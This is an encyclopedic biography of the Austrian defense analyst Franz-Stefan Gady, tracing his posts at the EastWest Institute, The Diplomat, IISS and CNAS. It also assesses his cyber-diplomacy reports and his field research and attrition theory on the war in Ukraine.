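# Franz-Stefan Gady: career and publications of an Austrian defense analyst

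## Education, posts and present role

Franz-Stefan Gady is an Austrian defense analyst and consultant in Vienna. He studies how armies fight and how they may fight in future, above all in high-intensity warfare, meaning sustained fighting between well-armed regular forces with heavy losses of people and equipment. He has written several books and advises governments and armed forces in Europe and the United States. He is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He previously worked at the EastWest Institute, the magazine The Diplomat and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London.

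An adjunct senior fellow is an outside expert attached to a think tank, or public policy research organization, but not on its regular staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025) wrote that its adjunct advisors "work closely with our core team", which places them outside that team. CNAS (2023) likewise welcomed Gady to its "lineup of adjunct professionals" and did not state his hours, term or pay. He therefore probably spends most of his working time elsewhere, although CNAS is the affiliation that most often follows his name.

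The latest dated description of him is in CNAS's *Franz-Stefan Gady on Why It’s So Hard to Judge Progress or Advantage* (2026), a notice of a podcast interview on June 17, 2026. It calls him "a defense analyst and consultant in Vienna" and an adjunct fellow. "Senior" was more likely left out through loose wording than because his rank had changed. The journalist Gudrun Doringer introduces him as a military analyst in *Between Peace and the Front Lines*, a 2026 interview for the newspaper Salzburger Nachrichten. The version on the website of Salzburg Global, which runs international meetings, adds that he is a Salzburg Global Fellow. This title is not a job and appears to mark taking part in the organization's sessions, one of which he had just spoken at.

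### From southern Styria to Washington

Gady grew up in the village of Lebring-Sankt Margarethen in southern Styria, near what was then Austria's border with Yugoslavia. In *The Return of War*, Gady (2024) partly explains why he took up the study of war through childhood memories. In June and July 1991, when Slovenia fought for its independence, the Austrian army deployed along the frontier and the local boys went to look at the armored vehicles. In July 1995, the army of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb entity, murdered more than 8,000 Bosniaks at Srebrenica. Gady, then twelve, could not understand why Europe, and Austria in particular, had not intervened. He says he developed a deep fear of war in those years that turned into a fascination with armies and strategy, though the real source of that fascination is still unclear to him. He wrote this almost thirty years after Srebrenica, in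 a book that argues for stronger European armed forces, so it is better evidence of how he explains his work now than of what moved him as a boy.

Gady was a soldier at nineteen. He was twelve in July 1995, so this was sometime between mid-2001 and mid-2003. He does not name the army, but it was almost certainly Austria's, since he is Austrian and the country has conscription. By his own account he was a bad soldier. When he was supposed to be learning how to lead a small reconnaissance unit, he was working out how a mechanized brigade might counterattack without control of the air.

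Gady writes that "nearly twenty years later" he filled some of the gaps by taking professional military education courses, which armed forces provide for serving and reserve personnel. This would have been around 2020 or soon after. A 2025 biography in the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis (German non-fiction prize) entry on the same book, *Die Rückkehr des Krieges*, describes him as a reserve officer but gives no rank, branch or date of commission. The courses may have been his route to a commission, but Gady does not say so.

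Gady's education is the least documented part of his public record. An early speaker biography, the Belgrade Security Forum's *Franz-Stefan Gady*, lists a master's degree in strategic studies and international economics from the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) at Johns Hopkins University, but gives no year. He must have had a first degree, since SAIS requires one, but the biographies from his employers, publishers and conference hosts do not name the subject or the university.

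Gady's first job with firm dates was at the National Defense University, the US military's university at Fort McNair in Washington, where he says he worked in 2008 and 2009. According to the Belgrade biography, he was an adjunct research assistant at the university's Institute for National Strategic Studies and worked on regional security. He was also an analyst at the Project on National Security Reform, a nonprofit that Congress funded to propose changes to how the US government organizes its security policy. No start or end date for that job has come to light. Later biographies list both jobs only as "various positions", which is accurate but hides how junior the university post was. Such a post was the usual way into a profession that Gady calls niche even in Washington.

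### The EastWest Institute and The Diplomat

He moved from Washington to the EastWest Institute, a think tank that also arranged unofficial talks between governments. He started as a program associate, was a founding member of its Worldwide Cybersecurity Initiative, and rose to senior fellow. The institute's website described his main task as "thought leadership" on national security and the future of war.

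It is unclear when Gady's senior fellowship began. His author page at Project Syndicate, *Franz-Stefan Gady*, attaches the title to an article on cyber conflict that he and Alexander Klimburg published on May 26, 2013, through the service, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers. This doesn't prove that he was a senior fellow by then, because websites often attach an author's current biography to old articles, and Project Syndicate may have added the title later.

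While at the institute, Gady also began embedding with military units, living and moving with them to observe them. According to the early Belgrade biography, he stayed with the US Army in eastern Afghanistan. He explains in *The Return of War* that he embedded because he never wanted to be only a desk-bound analyst. One of his models was the Austrian war correspondent Fritz Orter, who wrote that the real war is where the bombs land, not where the press films the launch.

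He pursued a second career in journalism alongside the fellowship. A later speaker biography, the Belgrade Security Forum's *Franz-Stephan Gady* (the misspelling is the Forum's), lists him as an associate editor of The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian and Pacific affairs, and still a senior fellow at EastWest. By the time the institute wrote its own biography of him, he was a senior editor. Neither biography is dated, so they don't show when he was promoted.

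The Diplomat's archive gives better evidence of how long Gady worked there, because it keeps everything he wrote in order. His author page, *Franz-Stefan Gady*, leads to 178 archive pages of twelve posts each, or a little over 2,100 posts. Page 176 covers January 21 to 28, 2015, so at most 24 posts are older than that. At the same rate of twelve posts in eight days, he would have written those in about two weeks. The Diplomat therefore most likely took him on around the start of January 2015, unless some of those early posts were occasional pieces from before he joined.

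Gady posted almost daily on The Diplomat until April 15, 2020, when he published two short items on arms sales to India. His next post came seven months later, on November 18, followed by one in June 2021 and one in April 2022. The Diplomat continued to call him a columnist, but his regular work there clearly stopped in the spring of 2020. Over the roughly five years before that, he averaged slightly more than one post a day.

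### IISS, CNAS and the conflicting biographies

The break in April 2020 is consistent with a move to IISS, the London institute that publishes *The Military Balance*, an annual survey of the world's armed forces, but does not prove it. No IISS page about Gady has turned up, and other organizations disagree about his title and dates.

The Diplomat's author page alone gives two versions of his title at the institute, "Research Fellow" and "Fellow". CNAS, announcing his appointment on April 14, 2023, described him as a former senior fellow there. But *Franz-Stefan Gady*, European Forum Alpbach's speaker page for the Austrian conference's 2024 program, listed him in the present tense as a consulting senior fellow. The Global Agora's *What Is Happening on the Battlefield* gave the same title. This podcast episode is undated, but it is most likely from the summer of 2023 because it discusses Ukraine's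 offensive.

A promotion would account for the difference between research fellow and senior fellow. The consulting title may reflect a looser connection to IISS. According to Les Rencontres Économiques' *Dr Bastian Giegerich*, a conference biography of the current head of IISS, Giegerich worked for the German defense ministry from 2010 to 2015 "while also serving as an IISS Consulting Senior Fellow". A person can therefore hold that title while working full-time elsewhere, much as an adjunct can at CNAS. Gady most likely left the IISS staff by April 2023 and kept, or took up, this looser connection, in which case CNAS was right about the staff post and Alpbach about the affiliation. Alternatively, Alpbach may have printed an old text. The connection had probably ended by 2025, since neither his biography for the German book prize that year nor the descriptions of him from 2026 mention IISS.

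The February–March 2024 issue of the institute's journal, *Survival* (66.1, Routledge), opens with an article by Gady and his fellow analyst Michael Kofman. This does not establish whether Gady was on the institute's staff, because *Survival* also publishes outside authors.

Counting biographies does not help much either, since many of them repeat the same text. International Policy Digest's *Franz-Stefan Gady*, which dates from his IISS years, and the CNAS announcement share whole sentences. CNAS put his time at IISS in the past tense and added Ukraine to the countries where he had done field research. The standing biography at CNAS repeats the announcement, so the three together count as about one source. Mistakes are repeated too. CNAS, Alpbach and The Global Agora all write "Institute for International Strategic Studies" instead of "International Institute for Strategic Studies". Alpbach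 also calls CNAS the "Centre for New American Security". None of this casts doubt on whether he held the posts, but an exact title in a speaker biography is weak evidence for any particular year.

The CNAS appointment is the best-documented step in his career. He joined the Defense Program, whose director, Stacie Pettyjohn, said she wanted him for his knowledge of the war in Ukraine and his work on future warfare in the Indo-Pacific. The British publisher Hurst also identifies him by this post.

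Alpbach and The Global Agora both name Gady as the founder and chief executive of Gady Consulting, but no founding date for the firm has surfaced. CNAS did not mention it in April 2023, although it said he had advised militaries on reform, so he may have been consulting before the firm existed or before he added its name to his biography. The earliest evidence of the firm with a certain date is from the 2024 conference, though the podcast would be earlier if it dates from the summer of 2023.

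| Dates | Post | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Adjunct research assistant, National Defense University | Gady |
| Unknown | Analyst, Project on National Security Reform | None found |
| Senior fellow perhaps by May 2013; start and end unknown | Program associate, then senior fellow, EastWest Institute | Project Syndicate |
| About January 2015 to about April 2020 | Associate editor, then senior editor, The Diplomat; columnist afterwards | Inferred from the archive of The Diplomat |
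| Perhaps from 2020; ended by April 2023 | Research fellow, later senior fellow, IISS | Start inferred; end from CNAS |
| Listed in 2024 | Consulting senior fellow, IISS | European Forum Alpbach |
| April 2023 to the present | Adjunct senior fellow, CNAS | CNAS; latest confirmation June 2026 |
| By 2024; still a consultant in June 2026 | Founder and chief executive, Gady Consulting | European Forum Alpbach; CNAS |

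### The vocabulary of his field

The title of Gady and Kofman's *Survival* article, "Making Attrition Work: A Viable Theory of Victory for Ukraine", includes some terms that soldiers and analysts use in a narrow sense.

Attrition means wearing down an enemy's soldiers, equipment and ammunition faster than the enemy can replace them. *Setting the Record Straight on Attrition*, published in War on the Rocks, recommends the military historian Trevor Dupuy as one of the least biased writers on the subject. Dupuy treated attrition as a plain reduction in numbers. Replacement matters as much as loss in judging who is winning. Suppose one army loses 1,000 soldiers a month and recruits 1,200, while its enemy loses 500 and recruits 300. The first army loses twice as many soldiers but still grows by 200 a month, while the second shrinks by 200. Amos C. Fox accounts for replacement in the *RUSI Journal*,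 arguing that a military wins when it inflicts more losses than the enemy can sustain, measured against its own ability to keep up its forces.

Maneuver means defeating an enemy through movement, surprise and disruption more than through attrition, or cumulative destruction. Western armies have tended to prefer maneuver, and analysts disagree about how freely commanders can choose it. Fox thinks that terrain, the position of forces and other realities often impose attrition on both sides, whatever they prefer. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Maneuver Warfare Not Dead It Must Evolve* defends maneuver but calls the opposition between the two "a red herring", a view it supports with doctrine, the official principles for how an armed force plans to fight. Current US Army doctrine centers on multi-domain operations, which are coordinated actions on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.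 It combines attrition and maneuver by requiring commanders to destroy enemy forces and also to dislocate, isolate and break them apart.

A theory of victory is an explanation of how particular military actions are supposed to produce the desired political result. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies set one out in full in HCSS's *A European Theory of Victory* (2026). On its account Europe can compel Russia to end the war in Ukraine only if Russia's leaders reach five conclusions, each building on the one before:

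1. The Ukrainian state will not collapse.
2. Russia cannot control Ukraine's major cities.
3. Russia cannot win the war of attrition.
4. A settlement offers Russia more than further fighting.
5. Future aggression would cost more than it gained.

The first three links concern the fighting, and the last two concern Moscow's response to it. A reader can dispute any link in such a theory, for instance by accepting that Russia cannot win by attrition but doubting that its leaders would ever admit it. Gady and Kofman made attrition central to their own theory for Ukraine and warned against imposing a Western, maneuver-focused way of fighting on that war.

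## Policy research and journalism

Gady relied mainly on documents, meetings and interviews in his work at the EastWest Institute, The Diplomat and IISS. At the EastWest Institute he worked mainly on cybersecurity, largely through the institute's unofficial talks, known as Track 2 diplomacy.

The Worldwide Cybersecurity Initiative, which he helped found, brought officials, executives and engineers together to discuss shared threats. Its first summit took place in Dallas from May 3 to 5, 2010. According to the EastWest Institute's *Protecting the Digital Economy* (2011), it drew over 400 people from the "Cyber40", an informal grouping of digitally advanced countries that included the United States, China, India and Russia. Robertson (2010), who covered the summit for the Associated Press, quoted a retired American general who said informal meetings were needed because officials cannot simply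 telephone their foreign counterparts, who are always guarded and wonder about the caller's motives. A second summit drew more than 450 people from 43 countries, according to the institute's *Cyberspace Cooperation*.

Attendance shows that the institute could gather people, but not that any government changed its policy. The initiative's more tangible results include a joint report by Russian and American experts on applying the Geneva and Hague conventions to cyberspace. The EastWest Institute's *Towards Rules for Governing Cyber Conflict* presents the report as the first of its kind. The institute named Greg Austin as the initiative's leader and Karl Rauscher as head of the American experts, but did not describe Gady's contribution.

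His part in the Abu Dhabi Process is even harder to judge. The EastWest Institute wrote that he "helped facilitate talks" between Afghan and Pakistani officials as part of the process. That could mean anything from chairing a session to preparing papers. The institute's biography of him gives no dates or results.

### Cyber diplomacy with Russia

In *Russia, The United States, And Cyber Diplomacy*, Gady and Austin (2010) asked why the two countries had cooperated so little on cyber issues after declaring a common interest in them in 1998. They found that the two governments meant different things by security. The United States wanted to protect networks and preferred police cooperation against criminals. Russia's term, "information security", covered what people read as well as the machines that carried it. Russia wanted a treaty that would ban offensive cyber weapons and let governments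 block foreign content they considered disruptive. American officials feared that such a treaty would give censorship a legal justification. They also doubted it would work, because a victim can rarely prove who is behind an attack.

The two authors consulted people in Moscow, Washington and Brussels over a year, and Gady interviewed Russian specialists in Moscow in March 2010. Four of the seven Russians they thank worked at Moscow State University, whose information security institute was the Russian Security Council's chosen scientific body on the subject. The report is therefore good evidence of what people close to Russian cyber diplomacy wanted, and weaker evidence of what Russia's intelligence services intended. (Its note on Gady also confirms that the army he served in was Austria's, and adds a period at the Austrian Foreign Ministry.)

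Gady and Austin proposed that the two countries lead four projects:

- A binding international agreement on public key infrastructure, the system of digital certificates and signatures that lets a computer check who sent a message. They suggested negotiating it in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.
- A worldwide version of the G8's round-the-clock network of contacts for computer crime, which more than twenty countries had joined.
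- A joint study of the law of cyber warfare, possibly through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which they thought the best of several poor forums.
- A joint NATO-Russia assessment of cybersecurity within about two years, with the Americans and Russians observing and joining each other's simulated cyber attacks.

The certificates would have made it easier to trace criminals, but also dissidents. Gady and Austin acknowledged this and pointed to an American proposal to require strong identification only where the risk was high. The certificates also had a technical weakness, because a digital signature shows only that the signer had the key, and a capable attacker can steal a key.

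They also predicted that the United States and Russia would come to see each other as important partners in cyberspace and "may even become active allies". They allowed "ten or more years" for this but considered the long-term trend clear. About nine years later, after Russia's interference in American elections, the Wilson Center's *A Cyber Treaty With Russia* described meaningful negotiations between the two countries as "almost impossible to imagine". Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made a partnership even less likely. The forecast had no end date, so it cannot be strictly disproved, but it was wrong about the trend.

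Gady and Austin's main mistake was probably their judgment that the Russian and American approaches "complement each other". They reasoned from cases such as the Kremlin–White House hotline and the joint center that watched for false missile warnings around 2000, where both sides feared the same accident. Election interference was a deliberate political act, and it belonged to the wider Russian idea of information security that they had described accurately in the report.

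### Cyber détente with China

In May 2012 Washington and Beijing publicly agreed for the first time to discuss the military side of cybersecurity, but they had no agenda. Austin and Gady (2012) tried to supply one in *Cyber Detente Between the United States and China*. They used official strategy papers, published results of other unofficial dialogues, and private discussions with senior officials and specialists from both countries. No public source documented American cyber espionage against China, so their account of it depends entirely on unnamed sources.

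Their main argument was that an attack that crippled another country's economy would also damage the attacker's own, so rational governments should hold back. Advanced technology products made up 31 percent of China's exports to the United States in 2009, and foreign investors were involved in more than 96 percent of China's exports of such products. American systems also relied increasingly on Chinese components. Austin and Gady did not extend this reasoning to espionage or the theft of intellectual property, which they expected to continue.

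They acknowledged that they could say only what was probable, because hardly any public research measured how far the two countries' critical systems depended on each other. Their first proposal was therefore a joint public study of that dependence. They also wanted China to join the G8 contact network and the two governments to agree on limits to espionage, starting with the distinction between spying for national security and stealing for commercial gain.

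Their comparison of military strength was weaker. They called a credible detailed comparison almost impossible, but then rated China's sophisticated cyber capabilities as "probably very low" against a high American standard. Doctrine and white papers cannot settle this because both sides keep their best capabilities secret.

According to RAND, formal talks began in 2013, but China broke them off in 2014 after the United States indicted Chinese officers over cyber espionage. In *Cyber Détente is Possible*, Austin (2014) urged both governments to take stock of what had gone "so horribly wrong". Austin and Gady had excluded espionage from their argument, so the collapse of the talks counts against their hopes for diplomacy more than against their economic reasoning. In March 2016, RAND concluded that the two countries had a stronger common interest in restraint than most people had supposed,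 and the EastWest Institute's *U.S./China Cyber Detente* welcomed this as in line with the institute's own work. But a common interest in restraint does not show that economic ties prevented a major attack.

### The risk of an accidental cyber war

In May 2013, Gady turned to American rhetoric in *Shaky Cyber Trigger Fingers*, written with Klimburg. The paper discussed a US Defense Department report that accused China's government and military of cyber espionage. The department had warned that the target of an intrusion can hardly distinguish spying from preparation for an attack. Gady and Klimburg concluded from this that a government might respond to spying as if it were an attack and start a conflict that nobody had planned.

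Gady and Klimburg thought poor oversight made this more likely. National cybersecurity usually involves at least five or six ministries and many outside groups, so senior officials do not always know what their own operators are doing. In their view, American deterrence added to the danger. The United States aimed its warnings mainly at China and Russia, but other governments heard them and built their own offensive capabilities. More than 40 countries already had some kind of military or intelligence cyber capability, and each additional country increased the chance of a mistake. Gady and Klimburg recommended that many states negotiate common rules together, instead of the United States dealing separately with dozens of them. They also wanted the United States to soften its tone and keep its cyber weapons as a last resort.

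The mechanism is plausible, but they gave no example of a misread intrusion that had led to fighting. Later research partly supports them. Pernik (2022), in *Cyberspace Strategic Outlook 2030*, drew on work by Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk to argue that authoritarian states' cyber operations mostly stay below the use of force and have negligible strategic effects. If so, such operations are unlikely to cause war in ordinary times. In the same volume, however, Jason Healey and Virpratap Vikram Singh found escalation more likely when political tensions were already high. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) likewise links escalation to geopolitical conditions. The 2013 warning is therefore more convincing for a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, than for a period of hostile rhetoric alone.

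Gady placed the burden of easing cyber tensions on Beijing as well as Washington. In *It's China's Turn to De-Escalate Cyber Tensions* (2014), he called on Beijing to be more open about its activities in cyberspace.

### Reporting for The Diplomat

Gady wrote almost daily for The Diplomat, mostly about military purchases, tests and deployments in Asia. Of twelve consecutive posts from March 2016, ten concern equipment, exercises or deployments, including an Indian test of a submarine-launched missile and China's advance payment for Russian S-400 air defense systems. The other two comment on North Korea and on Russia's partial withdrawal from Syria. He wrote more often about cyber policy at the start, when it was the subject of three of the twelve posts from late January 2015.

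In one of the March 2016 posts, Gady asks whether Russia's T-14 Armata tank was already in serial production. The head of Rostec, the Russian state arms conglomerate, had said it was, but Gady wrote that he had "alleged" it and kept the question mark in the headline. He was right to be careful, because a manufacturer's announcement is evidence of a plan, and delivery figures would be needed to confirm production.

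Gady predicted that a 2015 agreement between the United States and China on cyber issues, which included an understanding on the theft of intellectual property, would probably not reduce attacks from Chinese territory. In October 2015, Gady (2015), in *Can the US and China Cooperate on the First (and Last) Line*, reported that the security company CrowdStrike appeared to have confirmed this, since it was still detecting attacks on American technology and pharmaceutical companies by hackers with links to the Chinese state. He was more cautious here than he and Austin had been in 2010, but only weeks had passed since the agreement. The continuing attacks showed that China had not stopped, but it was too early to tell whether it would reduce them. He still favored closer cooperation between the two countries' computer emergency response teams, an idea from the 2012 report.

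The few posts he wrote after leaving daily reporting are closer to scenarios. In June 2021, he considered in The Diplomat how Chinese unmanned platforms could degrade Taiwan's air defense and disable an American aircraft carrier. Published ranges, numbers and doctrine are enough to make such an attack conceivable, but not to establish how many drones would get through jamming and defensive fire.

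### Cyber operations in a major war

At IISS, Gady examined what armed forces would need to combine cyber attacks with conventional ones. He and Alexander Stronell, a research assistant at the institute, wrote a chapter on high-intensity warfare in 2030 for *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030* (Ertan, Floyd and colleagues, 2020). The chapter covers only the opening stages of a war between NATO and a great power.

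Gady and Stronell started from the aim of multi-domain operations, which is to confront an enemy with several threats at once. An army might bomb a headquarters, jam its radios and disable its computers within a few minutes. Cyber attacks are hard to fit into such a plan. The most valuable military networks are often cut off from the internet, and finding a way in can take months. Authorization also takes time. When American forces attacked the Islamic State group's networks, cyber operators had to put targets through further vetting after the responsible command had designated them. Gady and Stronell presumed that this made it harder to hit targets that were available only briefly.

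They concluded that NATO forces would need a network linking sensors, weapons and data stores, with artificial intelligence to help commanders interpret the data and coordinate attacks. The forces would also need field units that combined reconnaissance, electronic warfare and cyber specialists, partly because some cyber attacks travel by radio and require someone close to the target. Junior commanders would need permission in advance to launch cyber attacks, since the enemy may cut their links to headquarters. This would extend mission command to cyber operations, so that superiors set the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it.

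These requirements conflict, because the more precisely a plan times its attacks, the less freedom a junior commander has to seize an opportunity without disrupting the plan. Gady and Stronell expected AI to help by coordinating actions as the battle changed, provided the technology matured. Their argument for delegating authority therefore depends on software that none of the three countries they studied had in full service in 2020.

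| Requirement | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with AI support | Air Force system in development, with early demonstrations | Separate projects, no single program | An aim without a funded program |
| Combined field units | Experimental task force since 2018 | Army division with a cyber regiment | None, and no plans for any |
| Authority to launch attacks | Mostly corps commanders and above | Probably government ministers | Central cyber service, under strong parliamentary oversight |

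Gady and Stronell judged combining cyber and conventional attacks "largely aspirational" in all three countries. They expected commanders to do so mainly at the start of a war, against targets such as national command networks, because armies might quickly exhaust their stock of malware and undiscovered software flaws. They advised NATO to write its own multi-domain doctrine, set common technical standards and practice the opening phase in war games. They also urged members to settle the legal questions beforehand. These were a particular problem for Germany, whose forces would have to prepare attacks inside foreign networks before a war began and might need parliament's consent to do so.

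The chapter is strong on plans, organizations and legal limits, which governments publish. Gady also interviewed spokespeople for the German armed forces and their cyber service. The service told him that it would apply mission command to cyber operations but also intended to carry out attacks centrally. Comparing statements with organization charts can reveal a tension like that, but not whether a combined attack would work in combat. Even the American operation against Islamic State left little to study, because the government classified most of the details. A larger war does not necessarily make the evidence easier to get. The editor Daniel Byman, in his introduction to Williams (2026) on the war with Iran, called cyber one of the hardest parts of that war to observe from outside.

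Gady returned to these networks in a chapter for Pernik's 2022 volume, this time treating them as a source of danger. As Pernik summarizes it, he examined how NATO's plans for joint all-domain operations could link conventional and nuclear command systems, and how this might lead to miscalculation in a crisis. He and Klimburg had raised a similar concern in 2013. An intruder looking for conventional targets in a shared network could appear to be preparing an attack on nuclear command.

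## Field research, military advice and the war in Ukraine

Gady also went to the front because he could not learn from plans and organization charts whether an army's ideas would work in combat. In *The Return of War*, he quotes T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who fought in the Arab Revolt, on how Lawrence's abstract interest in war became concrete in the field. Connecting abstract ideas about war with experience in the field became the guiding idea of Gady's own work.

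### How he gathers evidence

Gady's book opens in the summer of 2012 at a small US Army outpost in Paktia Province, eastern Afghanistan, more than 2,400 meters above sea level. He experienced his first mortar attack barely 24 hours after arriving. From a bunker, he heard two explosions and then bursts of machine-gun fire. A Taliban team on motorcycles shelled the base almost every day. A few days later, an army dog found a bomb on one of the patrol routes.

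An analyst in that position can see the ground, the equipment and how soldiers behave under fire, but he learns much less about the enemy. Gady could not have watched the mortar team from a bunker, so his description of how it moved presumably came from the Americans.

His time with Kurdish militias is much harder to assess. CNAS says he embedded with them, as well as with the Afghan National Army, NATO forces and the Ukrainian Armed Forces, and that he did field research in Iraq, among other countries. It does not name the militias or give a year, so readers cannot connect any particular finding to that stay.

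Gady had worked in Ukraine by April 2023, and Doringer wrote in 2026 that Gady frequently traveled to the front there. His best-documented trip, in July 2023, is the subject of The War Zone's *A Sobering Analysis Of Ukraine’s Counteroffensive From The Front*. Gady went with the analysts Kofman, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and Konrad Muzyka, who runs the firm Rochan Consulting. They called themselves an informal research group and talked to soldiers and commanders in the Donbas and Zaporizhzhia regions, though Gady declined to give exact locations.

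He published his findings on July 18 and said the group had been at the front that month, so the visit lasted at most two and a half weeks and may have been much shorter. Kofman recorded an episode of his podcast, *The Russia Contingency with Michael Kofman*, on the train home from another trip with Muzyka, which had taken about a week. Gady writes that some of his stays in war zones were so short that they "barely counted", and that he could always leave. A week is long enough to learn how a unit fights and what it lacks, but too short to see whether things are getting better or worse, which is one reason to go back often.

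### The 2023 counteroffensive

*Perseverance and Adaptation* (Kofman and Lee, 2023) dates the start of Ukraine's offensive to June 4, 2023. Ukraine's Western backers had put their hopes in combined arms maneuver, in which infantry, tanks, artillery, engineers and air defenses attack together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, said that by mid-July the United States and its allies had trained 17 Ukrainian brigades, or 63,000 troops, in this kind of attack.

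In 16 observations on Twitter, Gady described a war in which squads, platoons and companies advanced by meters with artillery support. He saw little large-scale coordination among Ukrainian forces, which tended to fight one after another instead of all at once. In his opinion, this was the main cause of their slow progress.

Ukrainian officials put more of the blame on minefields. Gady agreed that mines slowed the advance and that more clearing equipment would help. But Russian antitank missiles had stopped some assaults short of the first minefield. He also rejected the view that slow Western deliveries alone explained the lack of progress, and said the soldiers and commanders he met rejected it too.

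The antitank missiles show that mines were not the only obstacle, but not that better coordination would have got the attackers through, which Gady's own caveats make doubtful. He told The War Zone that the United States was the only Western country able to carry out such operations on a large scale, and that even American forces would have great difficulty breaking through these defenses. If so, the plan may have required something that hardly any army could do, and Ukrainian coordination mattered less than he suggested. In his December 2023 Foreign Policy article, *How an Army of Drones Changed the Battlefield in Ukraine*, he listed Russia's layered defenses, counterattacks and tolerance of losses first, followed by poorly coordinated Ukrainian attacks and late and limited Western deliveries.

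Several of his July findings concerned firepower:

- Ukraine had the advantage in tube artillery, but Russia kept its lead in multiple rocket launchers in the south.
- Ukraine was short of replacement gun barrels, and manufacturers could not supply them quickly.
- Russia was rationing shells but still had enough to defend itself, and had not yet needed its operational reserves.
- HIMARS, the American rocket launchers that had devastated Russian supply depots in 2022, had lost much of their effect because Russia was jamming the rockets and shooting some down.

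The evidence for the Ukrainian items on this list is better than for the Russian ones. A Ukrainian brigade knows how many barrels it lacks, but it cannot tell from the number of shells landing on it whether the Russians are running out or saving them for later.

Gady could also visit only units that would receive him, and these may have been better led than most. This weakens his finding that the officers and sergeants he met were excellent. Although he depended on his Ukrainian hosts, he criticized them for poor tactics, infighting and "Soviet style thinking" while the offensive was still under way.

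Gady was right to expect a grinding fight unless the Russian defenses suddenly collapsed. Kofman concluded in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the offensive failed, though it inflicted significant losses on the Russians over four months. The two men had traveled together and heard from some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

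Other researchers offer a partial check on Gady's account. An analyst who visited the southern front the same month wrote in CEPA's *Ukraine makes hard fought progress in the south* that Ukrainian troops had driven about 12 kilometers into the defenses south of Velyka Novosilka since early June. That is a little more than 200 meters a day over seven or eight weeks, which fits Gady's description. This analyst also withheld precise locations. A report by RUSI (2023), a defense institute in London, is easier to test than Gady's general remarks about the whole front because it studies the capture of two named villages, Novodarivka and Rivnopil, and readers can compare it with other evidence from those places.

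### Drones and the quality of troops

By late 2023 many analysts explained the stalemate differently, arguing that drones and other sensors had made the battlefield transparent. Any force that gathered for an attack would be visible at once, and artillery, missiles and attack drones would hit it before it could break through. Gady thought this explanation needed qualifying, because the offensive had also failed for more ordinary reasons.

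That was reasonable for 2023, but drones became much more dangerous afterwards. Rochan Consulting's *Impressions from the field research trip to Ukraine* (2025) describes elite Russian drone units hunting 10 to 20 kilometers behind the Ukrainian line. By then, supply troops and drone crews were suffering more losses than the infantry, which was also badly depleted. DW's *How Ukraine's war effort against Russia has evolved* (2026) reports that by February 2026 soldiers were spending weeks or months in shelters inside a zone up to 20 kilometers deep that no vehicle could cross. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* also found that sensors made surprise difficult and that precision weapons quickly wore down concentrated forces.

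Gady gives training at least as much weight as technology. He told Doringer that Russia lost its best-trained soldiers in the first days and weeks of the invasion, when they did not expect a real war, and had never made up for the loss. Reservists and volunteers with less training replaced them. Kofman's paper for the Carnegie Endowment supports this for 2023, when Russian units had become better at combining arms at the lower levels but still could not maneuver in large formations.

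Ukraine was also short of suitable soldiers. Gady noticed in July 2023 that the army was calling up older and less fit men, and two years later Rochan Consulting reported that more and more soldiers were leaving their units without permission. Both armies struggled to coordinate large attacks, so the difficulty was probably not caused only by Ukrainian training or habits.

### "Making Attrition Work"

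After the offensive failed, it was unclear how Ukraine could still win. Gady and Kofman (2024), in *Making Attrition Work*, asked how it could restore its military advantage as the war entered its third year. They had begun the argument before the offensive with "Ukraine's Strategy of Attrition", an article in IISS's *Survival 65.2* (2023). Read with Gady's findings from July 2023, their theory of victory runs as follows:

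1. **Ukraine cannot avoid attrition.** The 2023 article, in passages that Low (2023) reposted on his blog, notes that most major conventional wars involve attrition, maneuver and the rebuilding of forces.
2. **Attrition makes maneuver possible.** Maneuver had brought results earlier in the war because both sides had already fought a long battle of attrition.
3. **Better weapons help mainly by changing the balance of attrition.** HIMARS reduced Russia's artillery advantage and so helped Ukrainian attacks indirectly. It did not spare Ukraine the grind.
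4. **Ukraine should not copy a Western way of fighting centered on maneuver.** This is the warning of the 2024 article. Gady's observations at the front supply a reason, since the newly trained brigades could not fight that way on a large scale.
5. **Ukraine should first wear down the Russian defenses and then maneuver.** Gady defended cluster munitions on these grounds in July 2023. They would let Ukraine keep up its rate of fire into the fall and weaken the defenses until an advance became possible.

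Fox's view that attrition is often not a choice supports the first premise but not the last, because an army can be forced into a war of attrition and still lose it.

*Beyond the counter-offensive*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that Russian industry could not keep up with Russia's rate of losses at the time, but could replace equipment faster than the West was willing to do for Ukraine. For the time being, a war of attrition therefore meant a Russian victory. The paper added that Ukraine could win only by attacking, and so needed equipment, training and concepts that would restore maneuver. An article in the *New Statesman* pointed out that attrition brings victory only if the enemy's army collapses from exhaustion.

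Gady and Kofman answer the objection about maneuver well, because they treat attrition as preparation for it. Their disagreement with the European think tank is mostly about timing. Their answer on resources is weaker. Gady wrote in 2023 that a war of attrition always requires more ammunition and hardware and that Western support should continue. He thus accepts the objection and makes sufficient support a condition of the theory, which otherwise offers Ukraine no way to win.

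Even after a successful advance, Russia's leaders would still have to agree to a settlement, which is the political step in the HCSS theory. Battlefield losses may push them toward one, but they can choose to absorb those losses for years.

### The later course of the war

Gady soon became more cautious about what Western help could achieve. When the United States approved more aid, he argued in the title of a commentary listed by CNAS that the aid could save Ukraine from defeat but would not win the war.

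In 2025, attrition seemed to be working for Russia. Rochan Consulting reported that Russian troops had advanced 20 to 25 kilometers between Huliaipole and Pokrovske since July. Small groups slipped through thinly held lines and other troops followed. More than half of Russia's gains came from two sectors with only 17 percent of its ground assaults. This fits the premise that attrition makes movement possible, although the troops moved on foot or by motorcycle and a large breakthrough still looked unlikely. Hamel (2026) argues in *Russia's Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine* that Moscow had adopted attrition as its own strategy, to exhaust Ukraine and divide its Western supporters.

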